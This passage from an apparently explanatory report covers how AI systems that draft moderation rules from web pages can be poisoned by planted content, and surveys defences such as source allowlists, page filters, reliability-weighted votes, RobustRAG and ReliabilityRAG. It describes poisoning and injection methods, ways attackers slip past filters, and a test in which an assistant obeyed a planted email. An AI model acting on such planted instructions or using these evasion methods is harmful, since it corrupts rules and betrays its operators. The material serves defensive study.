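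The results are very different for gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open models for applying written policies. It gave exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases with independent rules, 2.0% with interacting rules and 0.2% with invented concepts. Some of the corruptions would probably work better than others on such a model. A widened condition can stand alone as a simple ban, the kind of rule the model handles best. The bond seller's exemption depends on another rule, so the model may fail to apply it and keep blocking the seller's advertisements.

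The mistakes can also favour the attacker. When rules interacted, most models made the largest share of their errors on exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, overlooking context that ruled it out. A reader model with this weakness might extend an exemption for risk notices to an advertisement that merely says "don't risk missing out". Models also matched keywords without checking whether the speaker affirmed or denied a claim. Under the widened rule about deposit insurance, they might block an advertisement that truthfully says a product is not insured.

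The way a moderation system presents the rules can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models one rule at a time, together with the other rules relevant to it, and then combined the verdicts. When rules interacted, this raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120B's score from 2.0% to 42.3% and GPT-5.5's from 35.3% to 51.5%. An operator who made the same change to enforce good rules more accurately would also make the system apply a false exemption more reliably.

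It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to advertising. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and a majority vote of other models decided which rules each conversation violated. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of those decisions, but nobody measured how well people would do on the same task. The scores also leave out cases in which a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the time when it received whole policies.

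A reader model's own judgment of harm can also limit the effect of a bad rule. The tests with deleted rules suggested that models sometimes block content they classify as harmful even when the rules allow it. This would probably limit an exemption for bomb threats. It would limit the bond seller's exemption much less, because a model is less likely to have a strong default judgment on whether a risk notice makes the word "guaranteed" acceptable.

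## Deciding which sources may be read

An organisation can protect a rule set by controlling which pages the drafting model reads. Excluding a page prevents it from corrupting a rule, but also from improving one. The strictest approach gives the model a few documents that people have chosen, and the loosest lets it search the whole web with a warning in its prompt.

Researchers have mostly worked on defences that act after the sources have been collected. Of the 56 papers on defences in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only four describe defences that act mainly on the collection, for example by recording where its documents came from. The other 52 describe defences that act later, such as when the system retrieves documents or writes its answer. Most of the attacks in the survey, however, begin with planted content.

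### Rules from named documents

In *ShieldAgent*, the operator supplies the source documents, such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, and the system does no open search for others. GPT-4o turns the documents into rules for checking the actions of AI agents.

GPT-4o first splits a document into separate policies. For each policy, it records the definitions of terms, the scope (such as a region, period or group of users), what the policy permits or forbids, and the source document. From the handbook of the software company GitLab, for example, it extracted a ban on accessing, changing, deleting or sharing confidential information without authorisation.

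It then translates each policy into logical rules made of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. One of the rules from the GitLab ban is:

(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user) IMPLIES NOT delete_data

In words, an agent must not delete confidential data for someone who lacks authorisation.

A first translation may be inaccurate or too vague to check, so GPT-4o revises the rules in two alternating passes. In one, it corrects rules that don't match the original text, replaces unobservable predicates, and splits compound rules into single ones. In the other, it groups rules with similar predicates and merges those that repeat or contradict each other. The passes continue until nothing changes or the budget runs out, and experts can then correct the result. The system then groups the rules by the action they restrict and learns from examples how much each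 rule should count. The researchers added this step because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them absolutely would block too many harmless actions.

Deep Policy Research would benefit from the same record of scope and source. The rule about "guaranteed" would then keep its country's name and a reference to the regulator's page.

In tests, the system identified an average of 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. These figures don't measure how much GPT-4o missed in the documents, because the researchers built the test by making agents violate policies that the system had already extracted. A prohibition that GPT-4o overlooked probably wouldn't appear in the test.

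Named documents also leave gaps. The system was least accurate at catching agents' factual errors (85.5% and 86.7% in two sets of tests), which the researchers explain often takes knowledge that no policy contains. One of their example rules for GitLab forbids fabricated content, and its listed source is only "empirical_policy", not a page of the handbook.

### Rules from trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request a user makes to an AI assistant. A language model writes the policy using only information that the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, this included the request, the date, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the text of emails, because anyone can send an email.

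In one example, a user called Alice asks the assistant to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets it send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it to delete anything. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make the check allow an action the policy forbids.

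The researchers gave the assistant 20 tasks, five times each. It completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that banned all changes prevented it from completing any. Another fixed policy, which allowed everything except deletion, let it complete 12.2 but didn't stop inappropriate actions. The researchers tested for such actions by planting an email that told the assistant to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the assistant obeyed even when its task was only to sort email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Because the researchers planted only one email, the result illustrates the idea but doesn't measure its reliability.

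Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that trusting more information makes policies more accurate but easier to attack. For example, someone could hide an instruction in an email address. But if the policy model can't read the addresses, it can't limit the assistant to Alice's team and has to allow everyone at her workplace. It also can't write a good policy for a request like "do what my manager's email asks", because the actions needed depend on text it can't read.

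A moderation team could apply the same principle by turning off web search and giving the drafting model the team's definition of the domain, the relevant laws and the team's past decisions. For Taboola's finance rules, this might work better than searching, because the rules missing from the web were internal to the company.

Clean sources don't guarantee a good draft, however. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that the model writing the policies is itself safe. The drafting model in Deep Policy Research turned a regulator's advice to investors into a ban on advertisers, even though the source was reputable.

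### Lists of approved sites

An allowlist restores web search but limits it to approved sites. The operator can include the list in the query, so that the search engine returns only those sites, or search normally and discard results from other sites.

Discarding results after a search can leave the model with very little to read. When Zhang and colleagues removed certain sites from the results of Co-STORM, one of the agents in the WARP experiments, it didn't search again to replace them. Dong and colleagues found that a bad page was more likely to influence an answer when the agent received fewer results. So a filter that removes many good pages but misses a bad one could make the bad one more influential.

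The main drawback of an allowlist is that the people who write it must know in advance who will publish something useful. They can easily list the financial regulators of every country where a platform operates, but they can't predict which small charity will be first to describe a new kind of fraud.

An organisation can use published ratings instead of judging every site itself. NewsGuard, for example, employs journalists to score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single set covering 11,520 sites.

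This agreement is of limited use for safety rules because it concerns the relative quality of news sites, whereas a drafting model mostly needs material from regulators, platform policies and specialist guides. A high correlation also does not settle where to set the pass mark, because two raters can rank sites in nearly the same order and still disagree on whether a borderline site passes.

Ratings also apply to whole sites, while the model reads individual pages. A good newspaper may carry sponsored articles and readers' comments. GitHub hosts the code of respected companies, but it also hosted the fraudulent page that ChatGPT took code from. Even official sites can carry outdated guidance or documents with invented references, such as South Africa's draft AI policy. A safer allowlist would name sections or documents, such as the conduct rules in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook,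 instead of whole sites. The program would pass only the main text to the model, without the comments.

An approved page can also change later. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and partner agencies abroad issued guidance on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. They ask operators to choose reliable sources, track where data came from and use cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code.

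A drafting system could store a hash of each approved document and send the page to a reviewer whenever the hash changed. This would catch the bond seller's altered copy of the defunct consultancy's guide. The system should compute the hash from the main text only, because menus and advertisements change constantly. A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since it was approved, so this method still relies on the approver having judged the text correctly.

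### Excluding pages that the public can edit

An operator can also search the open web but leave out user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking eight sites that host it and running all 176 of their questions through Co-STORM with and without the block.

| Average per report | No block | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| User-generated pages retrieved | 2.1 | 0 |
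| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The researchers conclude that blocking these sites stops the attack but makes the reports worse. The measured loss is only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They argue that the real loss is larger, because the model that graded the reports mainly rewards good writing and the diversity measure doesn't fully capture what first-hand accounts add. That is plausible, but it leaves the size of the loss unknown.

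They didn't rerun the attack with the block in place. That test was hardly necessary for pages on the eight sites, because the block keeps any text planted there from reaching the agent. But the block doesn't cover unlisted forums, comments on other sites or a new site that an attacker creates. The bond seller's fake compliance guide would get through if the seller published it on its own site.

How much a strict exclusion harms rule drafting depends on the subject. It would have removed the Wikipedia article behind Deep Policy Research's rule on shock advertising, but that rule was so general that Taboola would have lost little. Excluding forums would do more harm to rules about how people abuse each other online, because new forms of abuse often appear there first.

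### Open search with a page filter

A page filter lets the search cover the whole web and tries to remove bad pages before the drafting model reads them. The obvious filter is another language model. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check each search result, and it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, which reduced the attack success rate by about half for the two agents they tested.

The filter might do worse against a determined attacker. The researchers read its explanations and found that it mostly caught barely disguised pages. They hadn't told the model that wrote the pages to make them stealthy. In a separate test without the filter, asking for more persuasive pages made the attacks more successful.

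Screening with a language model also adds to running costs. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls their three agents made, while checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11%. Even the larger increase seems affordable, because an organisation drafts a rule set once and then applies it to millions of posts.

Filters that need less computation look for statistical oddities. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a string of random characters has higher perplexity than fluent prose. Some attacks on fixed collections use strange sequences of characters that a perplexity filter can catch. Zhang and colleagues tested three filters of this general kind on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. The filters ranked a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random clean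 one between 61.5% and 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even those scores depend on treating fluent text as suspicious, because the planted snippets were more predictable than ordinary forum posts, which are full of slang and typing errors. A normal perplexity filter, which removes unpredictable text, would therefore have kept the planted snippets and removed genuine posts.

Checking the finished report didn't expose the manipulation either. Manipulated reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions about the same topic were to each other. A false exemption would be just as hard to detect this way, because it might add only ten words to a rule set of several thousand.

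#### A filter with three checks

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on the documents that a question-answering system retrieves, typically 50 at a time. One check sorts the documents into three groups by meaning and keeps the largest. Another compares the opening words of each document with the question, because the planted text in the simplest version of the *PoisonedRAG* attack begins by repeating the question. In the last check, a language model answers the question from memory and rejects documents that clearly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence that the facts have changed. If the model is unsure, it keeps the document.

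The table gives the attack success rate on one set of 100 questions, with five planted texts per question. In the simple attack, the planted text repeats the question. In the optimised attack, the attacker has full access to the search component and adjusts the text to match it.

| Checks in use | Simple attack | Optimised attack | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
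| Largest group | 33% | 57% | 0.01 seconds |
| Opening words | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 seconds |
| Model's memory | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 seconds |
| Largest group and opening words | 3% | 53% | 0.01 seconds |
| Largest group and model's memory | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 seconds |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 seconds |

The check on opening words provides nearly all the protection against the simple attack, but an attacker can easily avoid it. When the researchers rephrased the question at the start of each planted text, the search component still retrieved almost all of them, but the check caught almost none. The rephrased attack succeeded in 45% of trials without a defence, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three.

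These rephrased attacks simulate an attacker who knows how the filter works in general. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knows which model sorts the documents or what the filter's thresholds are, and they call this their most important remaining gap. They also report that two older defences, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, did about as well as theirs when those defences were properly configured.

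Each check would have problems in rule drafting. An attacker who edits a forum thread doesn't know the drafting model's queries and has no reason to repeat one, so the check on opening words would rarely find anything. If a search about financial advertising returned pages from forty marketing blogs and two regulators, keeping only the largest group could discard the regulators' pages. The sorting also became so unreliable with only five retrieved documents that attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

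The check against the model's memory is the most relevant because it could catch false claims about well-known rules. But new rules aren't in that memory. When the researchers asked about ten recent events, the check was inconclusive every time and the model kept every document. This avoids deleting true news, but it offers no protection against false claims on new subjects. The exception for changed facts is another weakness, because attacks like *ToxicRAG* present false claims as updates.

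### A warning in the prompt

The loosest option is to let the model read everything and warn it that some pages may be unreliable. Dong and colleagues tried this with the same agents and found it largely ineffective. A warning helped more in the shopping experiments by Bi and colleagues, where it reduced recommendations of fake brands by roughly a quarter to a third on average. Most of those models were newer, which may explain the difference. Even with the warning, agents were fooled far too often for an organisation to rely on this approach.

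Dong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1-mini could recognise many unreliable pages when that was its only task, but often used the same kind of page when answering a question, even after a warning. They call this a "knowledge-action gap". It suggests that an organisation should check pages in a separate step rather than rely on another sentence in a long prompt. A warning is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add.

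### Source lists for two rules

The right choice can differ between rules in the same set. Suppose a platform operates in Britain and New Zealand and needs one rule about the word "guaranteed" in financial advertisements and another about messages that urge people to harm themselves. The second rule, the source lists and the slang below are invented.

| Source | Rule about "guaranteed" | Rule about urging self-harm |
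|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulators | Main source | Source for the basic prohibition |
| The platform's own records | Past decisions and required disclaimers | Reports from users who received such messages |
| Guides by specialist organisations | Not needed | Source for known tactics and terms |
| Forums and slang dictionaries | Excluded | Used only to find new phrases |

For the finance rule, the platform could approve the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, the Financial Markets Authority's guidance and each country's official pages on deposit insurance. These sources contain the prohibition, its conditions and most of what a reader model needs to judge whether a product is low-risk. Excluding forums loses almost no useful information, because a forum can't change financial regulations. Sellers will invent new wording, but the rule covers any claim that falsely implies low risk. A reader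 model can work out what "zero-worry returns" implies even if the phrase is new to it. The regulators' pages are enough for this rule, but they don't cover a company's own requirements on disclaimers.

The same approach fails for the harassment rule. Suppose players of an online game start telling each other to "go feed the gulls", meaning that they should drown themselves. A law may forbid encouraging self-harm, but it won't mention gulls, and the reader model will interpret the phrase as a harmless remark about seabirds. Specialist guides may add the phrase months later, but players will explain it to newcomers on forums within days. A system that excludes forums will therefore miss the phrase while it is doing the most harm.

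If the drafting model read the forums directly, trolls could claim there that a rival group's ordinary greeting is a coded threat, and the resulting rule would silence the group. The platform could instead have a separate program collect possible new phrases from forums and pass on only the phrases. This follows a suggestion in NIST's taxonomy that models handle untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces, and it leaves little room for hidden instructions. Before the drafting model adds a phrase to the rule, moderators could check users' reports to see whether people really use it as a threat.

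Forums also differ in reliability. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Reddit which found that communities with well-established institutions moderate themselves much more, while some others consistently upvote unreliable content. A platform that needs forums as a source of slang could start with the better-moderated ones, but the people who invent the slang may well prefer forums with less moderation.

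## Weighing sources that disagree

Carefully chosen sources can still disagree. Deep Policy Research is supposed to prefer rules with better or more sources, but Wu and colleagues give no formula for this, so the drafting model has to choose which page to rely on and may do so for poor reasons.

In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein tested what evidence sways language models, using real web pages that gave conflicting answers to the same question. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored qualities that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. The newer models in the shopping experiments by Bi and colleagues did respond to signs of evidence, but these were fake ratings and certificates for fake brands.

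The order of the pages can matter even more. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten search results for each question about recent news, with an injected instruction in one of them. Mistral-7B answered 49% correctly when the bad page came first and 12% when it came last. The effect was reversed for GPT-4o-mini, which answered 49% correctly when the bad page came first and 64% when it came last. Researchers have therefore developed methods that weigh sources by explicit calculation.

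### Ranking pages by type of source

The simplest method changes which pages the model reads. A search component normally ranks documents by similarity to the query, on a scale that runs up to 1. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply this by a reliability prior, a number that represents how far to trust that type of source before reading the document:

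score = similarity × prior

Their priors are 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these values by judgement, though published site ratings could also supply them. To fill five places in the prompt, the system fetches the 15 most similar documents, multiplies each one's similarity score by its source's prior, sorts them by the result and keeps the top five.

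Suppose a forum post about the word "guaranteed" has a similarity of 0.92 to the query, and a regulator's page has 0.78 because its language is more formal. Ranking by similarity alone puts the forum post first. Multiplying each similarity by the source's prior gives the forum post 0.92 × 0.40 = 0.37 and the regulator's page 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.70.

The researchers tested the method on 120 health documents and ten questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic. The priors contain no information about topics, so the reputable documents in this small collection were probably on topic more often than the others, which may not be true on the web.

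Ten of the documents contained deliberately misleading medical claims. The researchers had accurately labelled them as AI-generated or user-generated, but the method's reranking only reduced their share of the 50 places in the results from 16 to 14. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Misleading documents with the labels of better sources were harder to suppress.

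Pages on the open web aren't labelled by type, so a program has to guess. It might take the bond seller's fake compliance guide for an organisation's report, a type with a prior of 0.70. If the guide's text matched the query perfectly, it would score 0.70, the same as the regulator.

An optional step in the method could help the seller further. For each of a document's three nearest neighbours, it multiplies the neighbour's prior by its similarity to the document, then adds a tenth of the result to the document's prior. If a forum post imitated three government pages closely enough to have a similarity of 0.9 to each, its prior would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that this step made little difference in their collection, but they didn't test such imitations.

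Reranking also doesn't resolve the disagreement. If the forum post and the regulator's page both rank in the top five, the model reads both without their scores.

### A weighted vote

A vote can settle a disagreement if the question has a small number of possible answers. For example, does a risk notice make the word "guaranteed" acceptable? Let r be a source's reliability, meaning the probability that its answer is right. With two possible answers, the correct weight for its vote is:

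weight = ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

The fraction is the odds that the source is right. A source with r = 0.9 is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. When sources make mistakes independently, their odds multiply. The natural logarithm (ln) turns this multiplication into a sum, so the weights can be added.

In an invented example, one regulator has a reliability of 0.9 and each forum page has a reliability of 0.6. The regulator's vote has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and each forum page's vote has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It takes six forum pages to outvote the regulator, since five have a combined weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43.

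Both results are close. If the two answers seemed equally likely before the vote, the regulator has a 54% chance of being right against five forum pages and a 44% chance against six. If a system reports only the winner, its users can't see how uncertain the result is.

The result also depends heavily on each source's reliability, which nobody has measured for most sources. The table shows how many independent forum pages it takes to outweigh one regulator.

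| Regulator's reliability | Forum pages at 0.6 | Forum pages at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 6 |

A source with a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, because its answer is no better than a coin toss. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the source's support counts against an answer. An organisation can't use the priors from the reranking method as reliabilities, because forum pages have a prior of 0.40 and each one that agreed with the regulator would make the regulator's answer look less likely.

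### Copies and independence

If the six forum pages are copies of one post, they should count once, because a copy repeats the post's claim whether or not it is true. The vote is then 2.20 for the regulator against 0.41 for the forum, and the regulator's chance of being right rises from 44% to 86%.

Independence matters even more when a question has many possible wrong answers. The formula for two answers is a special case of a model that *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used to estimate the accuracy of websites. If a question has n possible wrong answers, and a source that errs is equally likely to give any of them, the source's weight becomes ln(n × r ÷ (1 − r)). Suppose the question is how much of a deposit the government insures, and there are ten plausible wrong figures. The regulator's weight is now 4.50 and a forum page's is 2.71, so two forum pages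 with the same figure outvote the regulator. This makes sense if the pages are independent, because two strangers seldom make the same mistake, but the result is badly wrong if one page copied the other.

The same reasoning helps to detect copies. Suppose two websites are each right 80% of the time, again with ten possible wrong answers. If they are independent, they both give the correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. If one always copies the other, those figures are 80% and 20%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared mistake 50 times as likely. Two pages that give the same obsolete insurance limit are probably not independent, though two that give the right limit may well be.

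Comparing the wording is easier, because a program can look for long runs of identical words and check which page appeared first. This would catch content farms that copy text verbatim, but an attacker can have a language model rewrite one false guide in twenty different styles. All twenty versions would still contain the same mistake, so a system should compare claims as well as text.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues assumed in their calculations that websites were independent. Earlier researchers had worked out ways to detect copying, but in 2015 nobody knew how to apply them to billions of sources. A drafting system that reads 300 pages has only 44,850 pairs to compare, which a computer can easily do.

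Copies of good sources should count once too. If ten law firms summarise the same section of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, their summaries should count as one source for what it contains. Their agreement is useful mainly as a check that each firm summarised it correctly.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Knowledge-based trust estimates reliability from the claims themselves. The researchers, who worked at Google, wanted an alternative to measures of popularity such as links, because a gossip site can have many links and few accurate facts. Their program extracted simple facts from pages, such as a person's nationality, and then repeated two steps:

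1. Use the current estimate of each source's accuracy to calculate how likely each claim is to be true.
2. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.

The program gives every source the same starting accuracy, 0.8 by default, and runs until the numbers stop changing. The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

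An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Two websites run by the bond seller disagree with a regulator on several yes-or-no questions about advertising. All three sources start with an estimated accuracy of 0.8. In the first round, the two websites outvote the regulator, so their answers get a probability of 0.8 and the regulator's get 0.2. The regulator's estimated accuracy then drops to 0.2. In the second round, the method therefore treats the regulator as usually wrong, and the probability of its answers falls to 0.015.

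If the regulator instead starts at 0.9 and the two websites at 0.6, the regulator's answers get a probability of 0.8 in the first round and 0.985 in the second. The method now reaches the opposite conclusion from the same claims. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues recommend using authoritative information to set the starting values. This seems essential for rule drafting, because the drafting system has too few pages on each subject to establish the truth from agreement alone.

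Their other main idea, which also suits drafting safety rules from web pages, is to estimate the accuracy of each extraction program separately from that of each website. A wrong fact may come from a mistake on the page or from the program that read it, and in their earlier work the programs' mistakes were far more common. In their example, five extraction programs read eight pages. Four pages correctly gave Barack Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan and two didn't mention it. Because some of the programs were inaccurate, the combined output contained 12 extractions for each answer, making the two answers look equally well supported.

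A drafting model also extracts claims from its sources, and it can introduce errors when it does. Deep Policy Research turned a regulator's advice to investors into a ban on advertisers. If that was a mistake, the model made it, so a system that weighs sources should not rate the regulator as less reliable because of it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies a similar approach to language models with a method called RA-RAG. It groups documents by source, which can be a whole website or a single social media account. The model answers the question once for each source, and a weighted vote combines the answers. The weights are reliability estimates computed automatically, because manual fact-checking takes too much work. If all sources were equally reliable, this would be an ordinary majority vote. Each additional source requires more computation,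 since the model must generate another answer.

Both methods need sources that discuss the same questions often enough to compare. A national regulator will appear in many comparisons, but a specialist charity might publish one page on a question that no other source covers, and then neither method can distinguish the charity from the bond seller's new website.

### Scoring claims from a model's own knowledge

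*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual claims because a page can contain both true and false ones. It is meant for questions that require facts from several documents. One such question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon was allowed to use as its mascot under a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The answer is Donald Duck, but a planted document states that the deal was for Mickey Mouse.

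A language model first breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relationship and an object. Another model gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10, based on its own knowledge. The system combines this score with how relevant the statement is to the question:

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It then builds a chain of statements. In the example, the first is that the deal let the university use Donald Duck, and the second is that Donald Duck was created in 1934. At each step, a model either adds another of the most reliable statements or stops because the chain contains enough to answer the question. The system keeps several promising chains at once and gives the best ones to the model that writes the answer.

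The researchers ran the tests once with ideal scores (10 for genuine documents and 1 for planted ones) and once with scores from a model. The figures below show how many of Llama 3 8B's answers to one set of questions exactly matched the correct answer.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no planted document | 49.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one planted document | 19.3% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% |
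| ReliableRAG, scores from a model | 40.3% |
| Removing low-scoring documents, scores from a model | 38.6% |

With ideal scores, ReliableRAG did better under attack than ordinary retrieval did without one. With scores from a model, its improvement over ordinary retrieval under attack was about three-fifths as large. Just removing low-scoring documents worked almost as well in this test, but ReliableRAG led by 4 to 9 points in most of the others. The quality of the scores mattered much more than using them in an elaborate way.

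Accurate scores are hard to get. Given one genuine and one planted document, the scoring model, GLM-4-Flash, would rank the genuine one higher about 86% of the time. For single statements, this fell to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower figure may understate the model's accuracy, because planted documents also contain true statements. GLM-4-Flash had also written the planted documents, so the results might differ for text by another author.

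Like the memory check in TRIS, the scores don't help with a regulation issued after the model's training. Short statements are also a poor format for safety rules. For example, "Advertisers, must not use, the word 'guaranteed'" has a subject, a relationship and an object, but no place for the exemption for low-risk products.

### Answering from each page separately

All the methods so far depend on an estimate of reliability. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which instead treats every page equally and limits how much any one page can change the result.

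RobustRAG gives the model one page at a time and asks it to answer the question from that page alone, or to reply that it doesn't know. A bad page can therefore corrupt only its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system then combines the answers by an ordinary vote. For short written answers, it extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards those with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

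For longer text, RobustRAG combines the answers word by word (strictly, token by token). At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next word from each page separately, and the system adds up each word's probabilities across the pages. If the word with the highest total leads by a large enough margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any pages. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one page can add at most 1 to any word's total.

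These limits make it possible to prove that an answer is safe. Suppose an attacker can plant one page among ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked genuine page. If the nine remaining pages split six to three, the planted page can only reduce the lead to two, so the result can't change. If they split five to four, the planted page could produce a tie, so there is no guarantee.

For written answers, the proof lists every response the attacker could cause and finds the worst one. On a set of 100 questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues proved that 38% of the answers from Mistral-7B would remain correct whatever one planted page contained, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. The other 62% have no guarantee, but many of them stay correct under real attacks. Under a prompt injection attack, 72% of all the answers were correct, compared with 5% for the same model without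 the defence.

The guarantee holds only if pages with useful, genuine information outnumber the malicious ones, because otherwise even a careful person couldn't tell which to believe. When half the pages were malicious, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. Calculating a guarantee also requires clean pages and the correct answer, which researchers have in an experiment but an organisation drafting a new rule doesn't. The organisation could measure how well the method works on questions it has already settled, but it couldn't get a guarantee for the new rule.

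A rule's prohibition may be on one page and its exception on another, and a model that reads the pages separately never combines them. Xiang and colleagues' method can give the model several pages at a time, which improves answers when there is no attack but weakens the guarantee. They leave questions that require combining information from several passages to future work.

Counting also removes rare information, true or false. With ten answers and the researchers' settings for short questions, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two answers. This would remove the bond seller's exemption for risk notices if it were on only one page, but it would also remove the correct exemption for low-risk products if only the regulator mentioned it.

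RobustRAG also protects only one question at a time, while a drafting system handles many and keeps every rule it finds. This gap is common among defences. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers covered attacks aimed at unknown future questions or at a whole collection, but only 2 of 56 defence papers dealt with such attacks.

### Keeping the largest set of pages that agree

ReliabilityRAG, the system by Shen and colleagues, also starts by having the model answer from each page separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the first model those pages in full, which preserves much more information than a list of keywords.

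If several groups are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. For example, if the largest consistent groups among five ranked pages are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, it chooses {1, 2, 3}. Checking every possible group is practical for up to about 20 pages, which form roughly a million groups.

The table compares the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten pages. In the attacks, one of those pages contained an injected instruction. The figures for short questions are percentages of correct answers, and those for biographies are quality scores out of 100 from GPT-4o.

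| Method and task | No attack | Highest-ranked page bad | Lowest-ranked page bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, short questions | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG, short questions | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG, short questions | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| No defence, biographies | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, biographies | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG, biographies | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

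The biography task is more relevant to rule drafting because a rule set is also long and detailed. Even without an attack, RobustRAG lost about 20 points on this task, while ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing. The RobustRAG version tested counts keywords, a method Xiang and colleagues consider less suitable for long text.

For larger numbers of pages, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples, has the model answer from each sample and then looks for the largest consistent group of answers. Higher-ranked pages are more likely to be in a sample. With 50 pages and the paper's settings, each draw is about 175 times as likely to pick the first page as the last. This weighting works well against bad pages near the bottom of the results but gives a bad page at the top more influence.

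Shen and colleagues prove that, if at most a fifth of the pages are bad, the chance of a bad page entering the chosen group shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. The proof requires a very accurate model for detecting contradictions. With 40 good pages, the model must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 1 in 80 pairs of good pages. The model they used was about 91% accurate on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Those tests also count mistakes that wouldn't matter here, so their results can't be compared directly with the 1 in 80 limit, but the guarantee probably doesn't strictly apply in practice.

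Shen and colleagues treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. The caution seems justified for rule drafting, since an attacker can also edit a popular forum thread that is already in the results, without manipulating the ranking. An organisation could still look for a consistent group of sources but break ties by type of source rather than rank.

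A more serious problem is that a false exemption may not contradict any other page. Suppose nine pages forbid misleading uses of "guaranteed" and a planted page repeats the rule but exempts registered bond sellers. The other pages don't mention registered bond sellers, so the contradiction check may find no conflict and keep all ten. Shen and colleagues assume that a malicious page will lead to a visibly different answer, which is less reasonable when the attacker wants to add one clause to a rule than when the attacker wants to name a different best-selling car.

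Newer methods still rely on most pages being genuine. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines a language model's numerical representations of them. In its default test, one of the eight texts is poisoned.

### Putting rules into a common form

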